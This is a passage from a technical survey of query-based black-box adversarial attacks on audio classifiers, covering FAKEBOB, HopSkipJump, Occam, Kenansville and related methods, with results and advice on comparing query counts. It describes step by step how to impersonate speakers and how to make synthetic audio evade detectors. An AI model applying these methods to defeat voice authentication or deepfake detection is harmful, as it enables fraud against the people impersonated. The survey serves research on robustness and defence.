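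| System | Task | Attack success rate | Average queries | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMM | Closed-set | 99% | 2,000 | 4 min |
| GMM | Verification | 99% | 1,950 | 4 min |
| GMM | Open-set | 99% | 1,900 | 4 min |
| i-vector | Closed-set | 99% | 6,200 | 47 min |
| i-vector | Verification | 99% | 4,200 | 34 min |
| i-vector | Open-set | 99% | 4,300 | 38 min |
| x-vector | Closed-set | 100% | 5,850 | 10 min |
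| x-vector | Verification | 100% | 4,600 | 12 min |
| x-vector | Open-set | 100% | 4,750 | 17 min |

The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 29 to 32 dB. These results are surprising because the gradient estimates must have been very poor. A four-second voice recording at 16 kHz has 64,000 samples, so by the formula above, 25 pairs give a cosine of about 0.02 between the estimated and true gradients.

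The number of queries varied widely around these averages. In the open-set attack on the i-vector system, voices that already scored between 1 and 1.5 needed about 200 queries, while those that started at −0.5 or below needed about 9,350. Impersonating someone of the other gender took 7,000 queries on average, compared with 1,600 for the same gender. The acceptance threshold was also lenient, and the system accepted roughly one in ten unaltered impostors. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold until the false acceptance and false rejection rates were equal, the open-set average rose from 4,300 to 6,250 queries.

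The perturbation limit mattered even more. In closed-set attacks on the i-vector system, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 brought the average down to 900 queries but left noise only 12 dB below the speech. At 0.001, the average was 13,800 queries, and only 41% of attacks succeeded.

FAKEBOB succeeded in 99% of attacks on the open-set i-vector task, compared with 33% for a particle swarm. Both methods used 50 queries per step and had similar limits on total queries. The swarm always succeeded when the voice's initial score was close to the threshold, and never when it was −0.5 or below. Swarms may need a good starting point because random movement rarely improves a poor candidate by much. Chen and colleagues tuned the swarm themselves, but Wang and colleagues found a similar gap on the transcriber DeepSpeech, where genetic and swarm attacks usually failed even after 300,000 queries, while attacks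 that estimate gradients could succeed.

FAKEBOB also fooled a commercial system from the Chinese company Talentedsoft in all 100 attempts, using at most about 2,500 queries on average. Microsoft's Azure service returned only a decision and a coarse confidence level, so Chen and colleagues had to transfer adversarial examples generated on their own GMM. Of these, 26% passed as the target speaker with $\varepsilon$ raised to 0.05.

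In a listening test, people heard noise in 20% of the adversarial recordings made with $\varepsilon = 0.002$ and in 11% of the originals. They heard it in 85% of the louder adversarial examples, which were strong enough to still work when played through a loudspeaker. Listeners also judged whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker. They said yes about as often when one recording was adversarial (55%) as when both were unaltered (54%), though the 54% shows that they found the task hard even with unaltered recordings.

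### Searching where the gradient is large

Although the cosine depends on $m/d$, perturbing a random subset of the samples does not save queries. Suppose the attacker adds noise to only $k$ of the $d$ samples, chosen at random. The estimate's cosine with the gradient on those samples rises to $\sqrt{m/k}$. But that part of the gradient has only about $k/d$ of the full gradient's squared length, so its cosine with the full gradient is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. Multiplying the two cosines gives about $\sqrt{m/d}$, the same as when all samples are perturbed. Searching a smaller subspace of dimension $k$ saves queries only if it contains more than $k/d$ of the gradient's squared length.

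Wang and colleagues found such a concentration in DeepSpeech. In a two-second clip, most samples had gradients near zero, and only about 5% had gradients of at least 80% of the largest. Their Monte Carlo gradient sign attack looks for those samples with a tree search, a method better known from game-playing programs:

1. Split all the samples at random into eight groups.
2. Draw a few small batches from each group, add the same tiny amount to every sample in a batch, and query the result. The average drop in loss per sample is the group's score.
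3. Choose the group with the highest value of $\frac{S_k}{\sum_i S_i} + \alpha \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N_p}{N_k}}$, where $S_k$ is the group's score, $N_k$ is how often the search has visited it, $N_p$ is how often it has visited the larger group it came from, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The second term favours groups that the search has neglected.
4. Split the chosen group again and repeat until only a handful of samples remain. Run several such searches to collect enough samples for one update.

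Testing samples in batches saves queries, but samples that push the loss in opposite directions cancel out and can look unimportant. The tree search helps because it favours groups whose samples push the loss the same way. The attack then tests subsets of the chosen samples to estimate the sign of each sample's gradient, and gets more than 80% of the signs right. It also updates the samples that changed most in earlier steps, on the assumption that they still matter.

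Against DeepSpeech, 98% of attacks on LibriSpeech clips produced the chosen phrase within 300,000 queries, and the attack needed 27% fewer queries on average than earlier methods. The saving is modest given how few samples matter, because finding those samples also takes queries and the important ones change as the attack proceeds. After 50,000 queries, the tree search had succeeded on 79% of clips, compared with 71% for random selection. These figures are a poor guide to how many queries an attack on a keyword classifier would need, because the target was a transcriber.

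An attacker can also search the inputs to a speech synthesiser instead of the waveform. In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran NES against five speaker-verification systems, searching either three seconds of audio or the short list of numbers that sets the synthesiser's voice. They used an existing synthesiser, YourTTS, and a version they had retrained so that these numbers matched the features in their own speaker-recognition model. The query counts are averages over successful attacks, and the budget was 50,000 queries.

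| What NES adjusts | Lenient threshold: queries (success) | Strict threshold: queries (success) |
|---|---|---|
| The waveform, 48,000 samples | 6,300 (100%) | 13,600 (100%) |
| YourTTS voice settings | 4,400 (97%) | 11,000 (73%) |
| Retrained synthesiser's voice settings | 300 (100%) | 800 (100%) |

The shorter list alone saved few queries and, at the strict threshold, made the attack fail more often. Most of the saving came from choosing numbers that affect what the system measures, as the calculation above suggests. Hwang and colleagues also built a version that uses exactly 50 queries. It submits 50 prepared voices, treats each score as a linear equation in the target's voice features, solves for those features and synthesises a voice from them. This passed the lenient threshold in 62–92% of attempts and the strict one in 17–60%, depending on the system. None of these attacks had to keep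 its audio within a perturbation limit of an existing recording, so they solve an easier problem than FAKEBOB does.

### Random search

In some score-based attacks, the attacker tries a random change, queries the classifier with the result, and keeps the change if the loss falls, without estimating a gradient. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes both this kind of hill climbing and gradient estimation as common in query-only attacks. In SimBA, the attacker takes directions from a fixed list, such as single pixels or single frequencies, and tries a small step each way.

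*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko et al., 2019) introduced an attack for images that changes a random square of pixels in each proposal, starting with large squares and moving to smaller ones. It shifts the pixels by the full perturbation limit. If the loss is roughly linear, this sacrifices little, because the best perturbation within the limit moves every value as far as it can go, and the attacker only has to find the signs. Each proposal takes one query, compared with 50 for a FAKEBOB step, and the loss never rises because the attacker discards every change that doesn't lower it.

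*Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) compared Square Attack, SimBA and Bandits on five image classifiers, with 100 images each. Bandits estimates gradients, and saves queries by assuming that they change little between steps and between neighbouring pixels. Square Attack succeeded on 96% of images, SimBA on 67% and Bandits on 37%. But Bandits was limited to 5,000 steps and the others had 10,000, so the comparison exaggerates its disadvantage.

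The choice of loss also affected Square Attack. On one classifier, it succeeded on 98.7% of images when it minimised the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class, and on 85.0% when it only lowered the true class's score. In a keyword classifier, lowering the score for "yes" can spread the probability over many other words without any of them overtaking "yes", whereas minimising the margin also raises the score of the closest alternative. The image classifiers had 1,000 classes, and Tariolle and Yger expect the problem to be smaller for classifiers with fewer, which would include most keyword and sound-event classifiers.

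Audio has no obvious equivalent of the squares that Square Attack changes in an image. *AudioMarkBench* (2024) applied the attack to spectrograms to fool detectors of hidden audio watermarks. On a spectrogram, a square covers a band of frequencies for a short time. On the waveform, the closest equivalent would be a run of consecutive samples all shifted by $+\varepsilon$. A run of 200 samples at 16 kHz would put most of its energy below about 80 Hz, where speech has little and many classifiers ignore the input, so short bursts of tone or noise would probably work better.

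## Attacks that see only the predicted label

A label-only attacker who adds faint noise to the spoken "yes" almost always gets "yes" back, so NES would give every noise vector the same weight and fail. Labels are informative only at the boundary between two classes, where the margin is zero and a small change to the audio can alter the label.

The attacker has to get very close to that boundary, because random noise hardly moves a sound in any one direction. Suppose the noise changes each of the 16,000 samples by about 0.002. Its total length is 0.002 × √16,000, or about 0.25, but it moves the sound only about 0.002 towards or away from the boundary. If the boundary is 0.02 away, the noise would have to move the sound ten times further towards it than usual, which practically never happens. A change of the same length aimed straight at the boundary would go about 12 times as far as necessary.

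Label-only attackers therefore usually start with a sound that the classifier already gets wrong, even if it is very different from the original, and gradually make it more like the original.

### Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues introduced the first well-known attack of this kind, Boundary Attack, for images in 2018. At each step, the attacker makes a random change that brings the misclassified input closer to the original, and submits the result. The attacker keeps the change if the classifier still gets it wrong, and discards it otherwise.

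Each try takes one query, and many tries fail close to the boundary. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) point out in *HopSkipJumpAttack* that the attacker makes no use of these failures, although each one shows a direction that leads back to the correct class. Their attack, HopSkipJump, uses both failures and successes to estimate the boundary's orientation.

### HopSkipJump

The attack runs as follows:

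1. Find a starting sound that the classifier gets wrong. In an untargeted attack, blend the original with more and more random noise until the label changes. In a targeted attack, take any recording that already has the target label.
2. Blend this sound with the original and use binary search to find the boundary. Try the halfway blend first. If the classifier still gets it wrong, try a blend closer to the original, and otherwise one further away.
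3. Add many small noise vectors to the sound at the boundary, one at a time, and record whether each result gets the wrong label. Use the answers to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction that leads straight into the wrong class.
4. Take a step in that direction. In iteration $t$, the first step to try is the current distance from the original divided by $\sqrt{t}$. Halve it until the classifier gets the result wrong.
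5. Return to the second step with the new sound.

The estimate in the third step is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B-1} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \big(\phi(x_t + \rho u_b) - \bar\phi\big)\, u_b.$$

Here $x_t$ is the sound at the boundary, $u_1, \dots, u_B$ are random unit vectors, and $\rho$ is the size of the test noise. The answer $\phi$ is 1 if the classifier gives the wrong label (or, in a targeted attack, the target label) and −1 otherwise, and $\bar\phi$ is the average of the $B$ answers. Binary search leaves the sound slightly on the wrong side of the boundary, so more than half of the answers tend to be 1. Subtracting the average removes this offset, much as pairing the noise vectors does in NES.

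These answers are nearly as useful as scores. If $x_t$ is exactly on the boundary and the clip has $d$ samples, the same reasoning as for NES gives a cosine of about $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt{B/d}$ between $\hat g$ and the true gradient. The first factor, about 0.80, comes from seeing only the sign of each change in the margin. For a one-second clip, 100 labels give a cosine of 0.063 and 100 exact scores give 0.079, so a label-only attacker needs about 57% more queries for an equally good estimate. Label-only attacks need many queries mainly because the attacker starts from a large change and has to find the boundary again after every step.

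Stepping further into the wrong class and then using binary search to pull the sound back also brings the attacker closer to the original. For example, a flat boundary might lie one unit above the original sound, with the current sound on it three units to the side, about 3.2 units from the original. A step of 3.2 units straight up takes the current sound to a height of 4.2. The line from there back to the original crosses the boundary only 0.7 units to the side, about 1.2 units from the original. With a cosine of 0.06, most of the step goes sideways, so a real attack makes much slower progress.

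### The queries in one iteration

The binary search takes more queries the more precisely it has to find the boundary. HopSkipJump stops when the blend is known to within $d^{-3/2}$, which leaves the sound no further from the boundary than the test noise typically moves it. For a one-second clip, that takes $1.5 \log_2 16{,}000$, or 21 queries. HopSkipJump uses $100\sqrt{t}$ test sounds, so later estimates are more accurate. In the table, choosing the step size is assumed to take two queries.

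| Part of the iteration | Iteration 1 | Iteration 5 | Iteration 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Test sounds | 100 | 224 | 400 |
| Step size | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 123 | 247 | 423 |

The first five iterations take about 950 queries and the first 16 about 4,800. A second version of the attack minimises the largest change to any one sample instead of the overall length of the change. It clips the changes instead of blending the sounds, and needs about 28 queries for each binary search.

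These settings can be too fine for 16-bit audio files. HopSkipJump sets $\rho$ to the current distance from the original divided by $d$. If the candidate differs from the original by about 0.1 per sample, the test noise is about 0.000006 per sample, a fifth of the step between neighbouring values in a 16-bit file. Rounding would remove or distort most of it. The last few queries of the binary search would also submit blends that round to the same file. An attacker who can only submit 16-bit audio would probably need louder test noise and a less precise search.

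### Distortion instead of success

HopSkipJump starts with a loud change that already fools the classifier and uses its queries to make that change quieter, whereas a score-based attack usually starts with a quiet change that fails and searches for one that works. Without a perturbation limit, HopSkipJump's attack success rate is close to 100% from the start, so the natural way to show its efficiency is to plot the remaining distortion against the number of queries used.

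Chen, Jordan and Wainwright reported such curves for image classifiers. The table gives the median of the largest change to any pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1) after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries.

| Images and goal | HopSkipJump: 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | Boundary Attack: 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
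| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.134 | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.379 | 0.289 | 0.038 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 | 0.615 | 0.596 | 0.326 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Boundary Attack because it measures the largest value of the change, while Boundary Attack minimises the total length. When Chen and colleagues measured total length instead, HopSkipJump still did better on every dataset.

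Choosing a perturbation limit turns such a curve into a success rate. With a limit of 8/255 (about 0.031), HopSkipJump succeeded on around 70% of CIFAR-10 images within 1,000 queries, while Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach that rate. Large inputs and targeted attacks required far more queries. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, about as many as nine seconds of audio at 16 kHz, and targeted attacks on these images still produced large perturbations after 20,000 queries.

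### HopSkipJump against a detector of synthetic audio

*MixedTruth* has the most recent results for HopSkipJump on audio. The classifier, TruMix, sorts recordings into eight classes according to whether they contain speech, background sound or both, and whether each part is real or synthetic. Its developers at Vanderbilt University took 2,000 correctly classified recordings with a synthetic part and tried to make TruMix label each one as the fully real equivalent. They used the version of HopSkipJump that minimises the largest change, and saved each attack's result after 100, 1,000 and 5,000 queries.

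They also checked whether the result would still be useful to a forger. In a valid evasion, the recording gets the chosen label, keeps more than 80% of its words (measured with a speech transcriber) and more than 80% similarity to the original voice (measured with a speaker-recognition model), and has a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 20 dB.

| Recordings | Queries | Chosen label | Words kept | Voice similarity | Signal-to-noise ratio | Valid evasion |
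|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100% | 2.4% | 63.9% | −1.2 dB | 0.13% |
| All | 1,000 | 100% | 13.1% | 72.4% | 4.0 dB | 5.25% |
| All | 5,000 | 99.8% | 24.4% | 80.3% | 9.0 dB | 9.75% |
| Real speech, synthetic background | 5,000 | 99.8% | 49.7% | 92.7% | 17.7 dB | 23.5% |
| Synthetic speech, real background | 5,000 | 99.6% | 25.5% | 81.5% | 8.6 dB | 10.5% |
| Synthetic speech and background | 5,000 | 100% | 18.3% | 81.6% | 6.8 dB | 4.5% |
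| Synthetic speech alone | 5,000 | 99.8% | 4.0% | 65.2% | 2.7 dB | 0.5% |

The 100% success rate after 100 queries means very little, because the perturbation was louder than the recording and hardly any of the words survived. With the published settings, HopSkipJump would not have finished its first estimate by then, so the result would mostly be a blend of the original and the starting sound. With more queries, the success rate barely changed, but the sound became more usable.

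The word test also makes the attack look weaker than it probably was. White-box attacks on TruMix with changes 40 dB below the recording got the chosen label 90% of the time, but only about 60% of the words passed the test, and valid evasion was just 27%. Such quiet changes shouldn't make speech hard to understand, so the transcriber probably did poorly on many of the unaltered recordings too, but *MixedTruth* gives no word scores for them. In a transfer attack, recordings with synthetic speech and background scored 0% for words at 35 dB, compared with 18% in the much noisier results above.

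It is therefore fairer to compare the 9.75% with the white-box attack's 27%. The label-only attack reached about a third of that with 5,000 queries, and might have come closer with more. In the targeted attacks on ImageNet, the median change shrank by a third between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, then by more than half between 5,000 and 20,000.

### Occam and NP-Attack

Two earlier attacks on speech systems tried to reduce the distortion faster. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Occam, which divides the audio samples into groups and runs a simplified form of the evolution strategy CMA-ES on one group at a time. MAIA later used CMA-ES to search a music generator's settings.

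To impersonate a speaker, Occam starts from a recording of that person and uses binary search to approach the decision boundary. It then draws random changes to one group of samples, with a slight pull towards the attacker's original sound. If a candidate is further from the original than the current best, the attacker discards it without a query. Otherwise the attacker submits it and keeps it if the classifier still returns the target label. Each success makes the pull 1.5 times stronger, and each failure weakens it by about 10%. Successful changes also guide the next draws.

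Zheng and colleagues tested Occam on commercial services from Microsoft, Google and several Chinese companies. They allowed 10,000 queries for each speaker-recognition attack and up to 30,000 for each transcription attack. The table shows the average final signal-to-noise ratio. All three attacks succeeded every time.

| Task | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | Occam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker recognition | 7.9 dB | 6.1 dB | 14.1 dB |
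| Transcription | 8.5 dB | 6.3 dB | 14.4 dB |

HopSkipJump did worse than Boundary Attack here, the reverse of the result on images. Each attack was tried only ten times on each service, so the difference may be partly chance. If the services received 16-bit files, rounding may also have weakened HopSkipJump, because its test noise is so faint. Occam's advantage is larger and appeared on every service, but its noise was still only about 14 dB below the recording, compared with about 30 dB for FAKEBOB, which uses scores.

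The other attack, NP-Attack, comes from *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition* (2022). It looks for the direction in which the boundary is closest. To measure the distance in one direction, the attacker adds larger and larger changes until the transcript contains an error, then uses binary search to find the smallest change that causes one. The attacker trains a small neural network to predict these distances, then uses its exact gradients to find directions where the predicted distance is short, without querying the target. They then measure the true distances in those directions and retrain the network on the results.

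On 100 LibriSpeech recordings, NP-Attack needed about 100 queries when the perturbation limit was 0.1. With 5,000 queries, its largest change to a recording fell to 0.022 on average, compared with 0.028 for Sign-OPT, which estimates the gradient of the distance, and 0.064 for an attack based on Bayesian optimisation.

NP-Attack's 100 queries and Occam's 10,000 to 30,000 are for very different tasks. NP-Attack succeeds if any word in the transcript changes, and its perturbation limit of 0.1 is 50 times the 0.002 used in the speaker-recognition experiments. Occam has to make the model output a chosen phrase or speaker, and then uses more queries to make the perturbation quieter.

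### Searching only for the signs

Recent label-only attacks on images no longer estimate the normal. Like Square Attack, they search only for the sign of each change and move every value by the same amount $r$. RayS starts with every sign positive, flips the signs of one block of values at a time, and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. After trying every block, it halves the blocks and repeats the process. ADBA flips two neighbouring blocks separately and first tests each version at the current $r$. If neither version changes the predicted label, ADBA rejects both after two queries, without a binary search.

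Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, analysed why such searches work. They first considered an attacker who draws complete sets of signs at random and hopes that one points roughly along the gradient. To reach a cosine of at least $\zeta$ with a failure probability of at most $p$, their guarantee requires

$$m \geq \ln(1/p)\; e^{C d \zeta^2}$$

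draws, where $C$ is a constant of at least 1. With $C = 1$, a cosine of 0.1 and an even chance of success, a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values needs about 15 trillion draws. A one-second clip would need around $10^{69}$. HopSkipJump could reach the same cosine with about 250 labels, because it averages its random directions instead of waiting for a single good one.

Searching in blocks avoids this explosion. Liu and colleagues show that the final signs match the gradient's signs well if the search chooses nearly the best block in each round and the gradient is spread fairly evenly over the values. Both conditions may fail for audio. In DeepSpeech, only about 5% of the samples had large gradients. Sound waves also alternate between positive and negative, so neighbouring samples may have gradients of opposite sign, and flipping a whole block could help some samples and harm others.

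The starting direction matters too. Liu and colleagues' attack, DPAttack, starts with noise that takes no queries to make and has most of its energy at the frequencies where the image varies most. On a standard ImageNet classifier, the boundary was 0.078 away on average in this direction, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise and 0.518 for RayS's starting direction. DPAttack then keeps neighbouring values with the same sign together when it divides them into blocks. An audio attacker could similarly start with noise shaped like the recording's spectrum, which might also be harder to hear because the recording would partly mask it.

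### Kenansville

An attacker can use even fewer queries by fixing the kind of change in advance and searching only for how much of it to apply. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues remove the weakest parts of a sound, on the theory that classifiers rely on details that listeners barely notice. The title comes from a system that transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville".

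The attack first splits the recording into components. One version uses the discrete Fourier transform, which represents the sound as a sum of pure tones:

$$F_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}.$$

The size of $F_k$ gives the strength of tone $k$. The attacker sets every component weaker than a threshold to zero, rebuilds the sound from the rest and submits it. They raise the threshold if the label is still correct, and lower it to restore some of the sound if the label is wrong. A second version uses singular spectrum analysis, which derives the components from the recording instead of from fixed tones.

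A one-second clip at 16 kHz has 8,001 frequency components, so binary search needs about 13 queries to find how many to remove. Abdullah and colleagues allowed at most 15 queries per word. Binary search is reliable only if removing more components never changes the label back once it has changed. Otherwise, it can miss a smaller change that would also have worked.

Abdullah and colleagues tested the attack on the 1,000 most common English words and five speech transcribers. Every transcriber eventually got at least 85% of the words wrong while the speech stayed intelligible. With singular spectrum analysis, each got at least half wrong before the mean squared change to the audio reached 0.01. If the audio ran from −1 to 1, that is a typical change of 0.1 per sample. Added noise of that size would be very loud, but they heard no drop in quality, probably because they had removed parts of the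 speech instead of adding to it.

For speaker recognition, they trained Microsoft's Azure service to identify 20 people and altered one speech sound in each test sentence. They removed half the components within a window of about 31 milliseconds, without searching for a threshold. Across the transcription and speaker tasks, they report error rates of up to 100%.

Everyday effects can also sometimes fool a classifier without a search. Adding the echo of a large room to the speech made TruMix accept 22.4% of recordings with synthetic parts as real, compared with 4.7% when they were unaltered. Neither added echo nor Kenansville lets the attacker choose which wrong label the classifier gives. If removing weak components makes a word unintelligible before the label changes, a Kenansville attacker has nothing else to adjust, while HopSkipJump can keep searching in other directions.

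## Counting steps, queries and success

One step of FAKEBOB takes 50 queries, one step of HopSkipJump takes roughly 120 to 420, and one step of a white-box attack takes none. Many studies report only steps, so readers have to convert these to queries before comparing the efficiency of two attacks.

### From steps to queries

An attack's maximum number of queries is the number per step multiplied by the maximum number of steps. In their 2022 tests of defences, Chen and colleagues limited FAKEBOB to 200 steps of 50 queries, or about 10,000. Checking after each step whether the new sound already works would add 200. For a second speaker-recognition model, they used 300 queries per step to estimate the gradient better, which raises the maximum to 60,000.

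The table gives the ceilings for several published settings. The last two rows are attacks on image classifiers by Tariolle and Yger.

| Attack | Queries per step | Maximum steps | Query ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAKEBOB, 2019 | 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| FAKEBOB, 2022 | 50 | 200 | 10,000 |
| FAKEBOB, 2022, second model | 300 | 200 | 60,000 |
| SirenAttack | 25 | 9,000 (300 rounds of 30) | 225,000 |
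| Kenansville, 2022 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Square Attack | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| SimBA | 1 or 2 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

SimBA needs a second query only when its first direction fails. It averaged 1.4 to 1.5 queries per step, so with the same limit on steps it could make 40 to 50% more queries than Square Attack.

Success rates can be misleading when attacks have different query limits. Against an undefended i-vector system, Chen and colleagues measured attack success rates of 80.2% for FAKEBOB and 81.3% for SirenAttack, but SirenAttack was allowed more than 22 times as many queries.

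Most attacks stop at the first success, so they usually use far fewer queries than the maximum. In the 2019 closed-set experiments on the GMM system, FAKEBOB averaged 2,000 queries, 4% of the maximum. With 25 particles, SirenAttack would need about 250 queries to turn "yes" into "stop", an easy case that took 10 iterations, and about 4,000 to turn "stop" into "yes", which took 160.

In a white-box attack, the attacker normally computes one gradient per step on their own copy of the model. They can take 100 steps and submit only the finished sound to the remote service. Some papers nevertheless call these computations queries. Against a model that randomises its input, Chen and colleagues averaged 275 gradients at each of 100 steps and reported 27,500 queries, compared with 100 for a model without the randomness. These numbers count gradient computations, so they aren't comparable with FAKEBOB's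 10,000 queries.

### Averages that leave out the failures

Suppose an attacker tries the same 100 sounds on two models, with a budget of 10,000 queries per sound. Ninety attacks succeed against model A, after 1,000 queries on average, and 40 succeed against model B, after 800 on average.

The mean over successes makes B look cheaper to attack, because it leaves out the 60 sounds on which the attacker spent 10,000 queries and got nothing. The usual correction is to count each failure at the full budget. If a share $s$ of attacks succeeds after $m$ queries on average, and the budget is $Q$, the mean becomes

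$$\bar q = s\,m + (1-s)\,Q.$$

For A this gives 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,900 queries. For B it gives 0.4 × 800 + 0.6 × 10,000 = 6,320. Attacking B now takes more than three times as many queries as attacking A.

This mean depends on the budget. If the attacker allowed 50,000 queries and no further sounds succeeded, the mean would rise to 5,900 for A and 30,320 for B, with both models unchanged. The mean also understates the number of queries needed to fool the model on every sound, since the failed attacks would need more queries than the budget allows or might never succeed. Researchers therefore have to report the budget and the success rate with the mean.

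Dividing $\bar q$ by $s$ gives the number of queries per successful adversarial example, which is about 2,100 for A and 15,800 for B. An attacker who doesn't care which recording is usable would probably look at this number.

The median is the number of queries used on the middle sound when the sounds are sorted from fewest queries to most. A median over successes only has the same flaw as the mean. A median over all sounds, with failures placed last, doesn't depend on the value given to a failure, as long as more than half the attacks succeed. For B, the median over all sounds is more than 10,000 queries.

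### The curve of success against queries

A curve showing the share of sounds fooled within a given number of queries contains all of these statistics. The table gives five points on invented curves that fit the averages above.

| Queries allowed per sound | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45% | 65% | 78% | 88% | 90% |
| Model B | 22% | 31% | 36% | 40% | 40% |

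If $F(q)$ is the share fooled within $q$ queries, the mean with failures counted at the full budget is the area above the curve:

$$\bar q = \int_0^{Q} \big(1 - F(q)\big)\, dq.$$

The curve also shows when an attacker would do better to abandon a sound. Suppose the successes within the first 1,000 queries take 400 on average for both models. An attacker who abandons every sound at 1,000 then spends about 940 queries per success on A and 2,600 on B. B therefore takes 2.8 times as many queries per success as A, compared with 7.5 times when the attacker always uses the full budget. A defence can look much stronger against an attacker who persists with hopeless sounds than against one who moves on.

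An average is least useful when sounds are either very easy or very hard to attack. Tariolle and Yger attacked 50 images on an adversarially trained classifier and found that most attacks either succeeded within 100 steps or failed at the limit, with only 9 or 10 in between. With 22 failures counted at a limit of 10,000 steps, the mean would be at least 4,400, though hardly any of the images took about that many.

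### Opportunistic target selection

Tariolle and Yger's method, opportunistic target selection, shows how an improvement can look like a higher cost. The attacker starts with an untargeted attack that only lowers the true class's score. After a few steps, the attacker notes which wrong class has the highest score and spends the rest of the budget raising that score.

The table shows results for Square Attack on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with a budget of 15,000 queries. The medians cover only successful attacks. The means appear to include failed attacks, counting each as 15,000 queries.

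| What the attacker minimises | Attack success rate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the true class | 85.0% | 335 | 2,601 |
| The same, with opportunistic selection | 98.0% | 756 | 1,791 |
| Margin | 98.7% | 366 | 1,453 |

With opportunistic selection, the success rate rose by 13 percentage points and the mean number of queries fell by almost a third, but the median more than doubled. If the means include failed attacks, the mean for successful attacks also rose, from about 410 queries to 1,520.

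Tariolle and Yger attribute the higher median to survivor bias. Attacks that used to fail on some images now succeed after many queries, so the median includes their query counts for the first time. This is probably only part of the explanation. Adding 13 slow successes to the original 85 moves the median from the 43rd-lowest query count to about the 49th, and query counts would have to rise steeply between those two for the median to double. Opportunistic selection may also have slowed some attacks that would have succeeded without it.

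A paired mean would help separate the two effects. It covers only the images that both versions fool, so newly successful images can't affect it. But it can't replace the success rate, because most of the benefit here comes from images that only one version fools.

Success depends heavily on which wrong class the attacker targets. With a target picked at random, the success rate on ResNet-50 was 53% for Square Attack and 14% for SimBA, compared with 81% and 43% with no target in the main experiments. Targeting the runner-up class on the unaltered image worked almost as well as waiting a few steps before choosing. Opportunistic selection did not help when Square Attack already minimised the margin, or with Bandits, which estimates gradients. It also made no significant difference on two adversarially trained classifiers, where few images were of medium difficulty.

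### What to hold fixed when comparing two models

To find out whether a change in training makes a model harder to attack, researchers have to keep everything else about the attack the same. In the two FAKEBOB experiments from 2022, the attack left 19.8% of recordings correctly classified on the i-vector system and 0.35% on AudioNet, a neural network with ordinary training. These percentages can't show which model is easier to fool, because the attacker could make six times as many queries to AudioNet, which also had to distinguish 251 speakers instead of 10 and was tested on recordings nearly three times as long.

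To be comparable, two attacks need the same limit $\varepsilon$, applied to the same representation of the sound, and the same goal. A smaller $\varepsilon$ or a target label usually increases the number of queries needed. Suya and colleagues recommend including these harder settings because nearly every attack succeeds in easy ones, which hides real differences between attacks.

**Initial accuracy.** Chen and colleagues (2022) define the attack success rate as 100% minus accuracy under attack, which counts recordings that the model already got wrong as successes. The effect is tiny when the initial accuracy is 99.8%, but it can be large for weaker models. Suppose two models have 40% accuracy under attack, but one started at 99% and the other at 84%. Both have a success rate of 60% by this definition. Counting only sounds that were classified correctly before the attack, the rates are 59.6%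 and 52.4%. It is better still to attack only sounds that both models classify correctly, as Suya and colleagues did with their 100 images.

An attacker who stops as soon as the label changes needs fewer queries than one who continues until the margin is safely negative. The success check also has to use the same file format, since rounding can undo a narrow success. The query count also depends on how often the attacker checks. If FAKEBOB checks once per step, even the easiest sound takes 50 queries, or 300 with the larger number of trial sounds.

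The planned query budget can also change how an attack searches. Square Attack uses the budget to decide when to shrink its squares, so after 1,000 queries of a 10,000-query run, its squares are still larger than they would be near the end of a 1,000-query run. The first 1,000 queries of the longer run therefore don't show what an attacker limited to 1,000 would achieve.

**Attack tuning.** Comparing models under identical attack settings isn't always fair. In white-box attacks on two adversarially trained speaker models, Chen and colleagues found that steps of $\varepsilon/20$ worked best against one and $\varepsilon/40$ against the other. Using only one step size would have made one of the models look stronger than it was. It is fairer to tune the attack with equal effort for each model, then count the steps or queries it needs on sounds that weren't used for tuning.

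The number of queries an attack needs depends partly on whether the attacker has substitute models. When Suya and colleagues used four substitute models to produce Square Attack's starting points, its average fell from 2,317 queries to 117, and every attack still succeeded. If an attacker had substitutes for only one of two models being compared, that model would therefore look far weaker.

Some sounds are much easier to attack than others. In the 2019 experiments on the GMM and i-vector systems, FAKEBOB needed roughly 1.5 to 4.4 times as many queries to impersonate a speaker of the other gender as one of the same gender, depending on the system and task. In one of Suya and colleagues' image experiments, about 35% of attacks succeeded on Square Attack's first query, before the attack had used any feedback from the model. A comparison of two models should therefore use the same sounds for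 both, and the same target labels if the attack is targeted.

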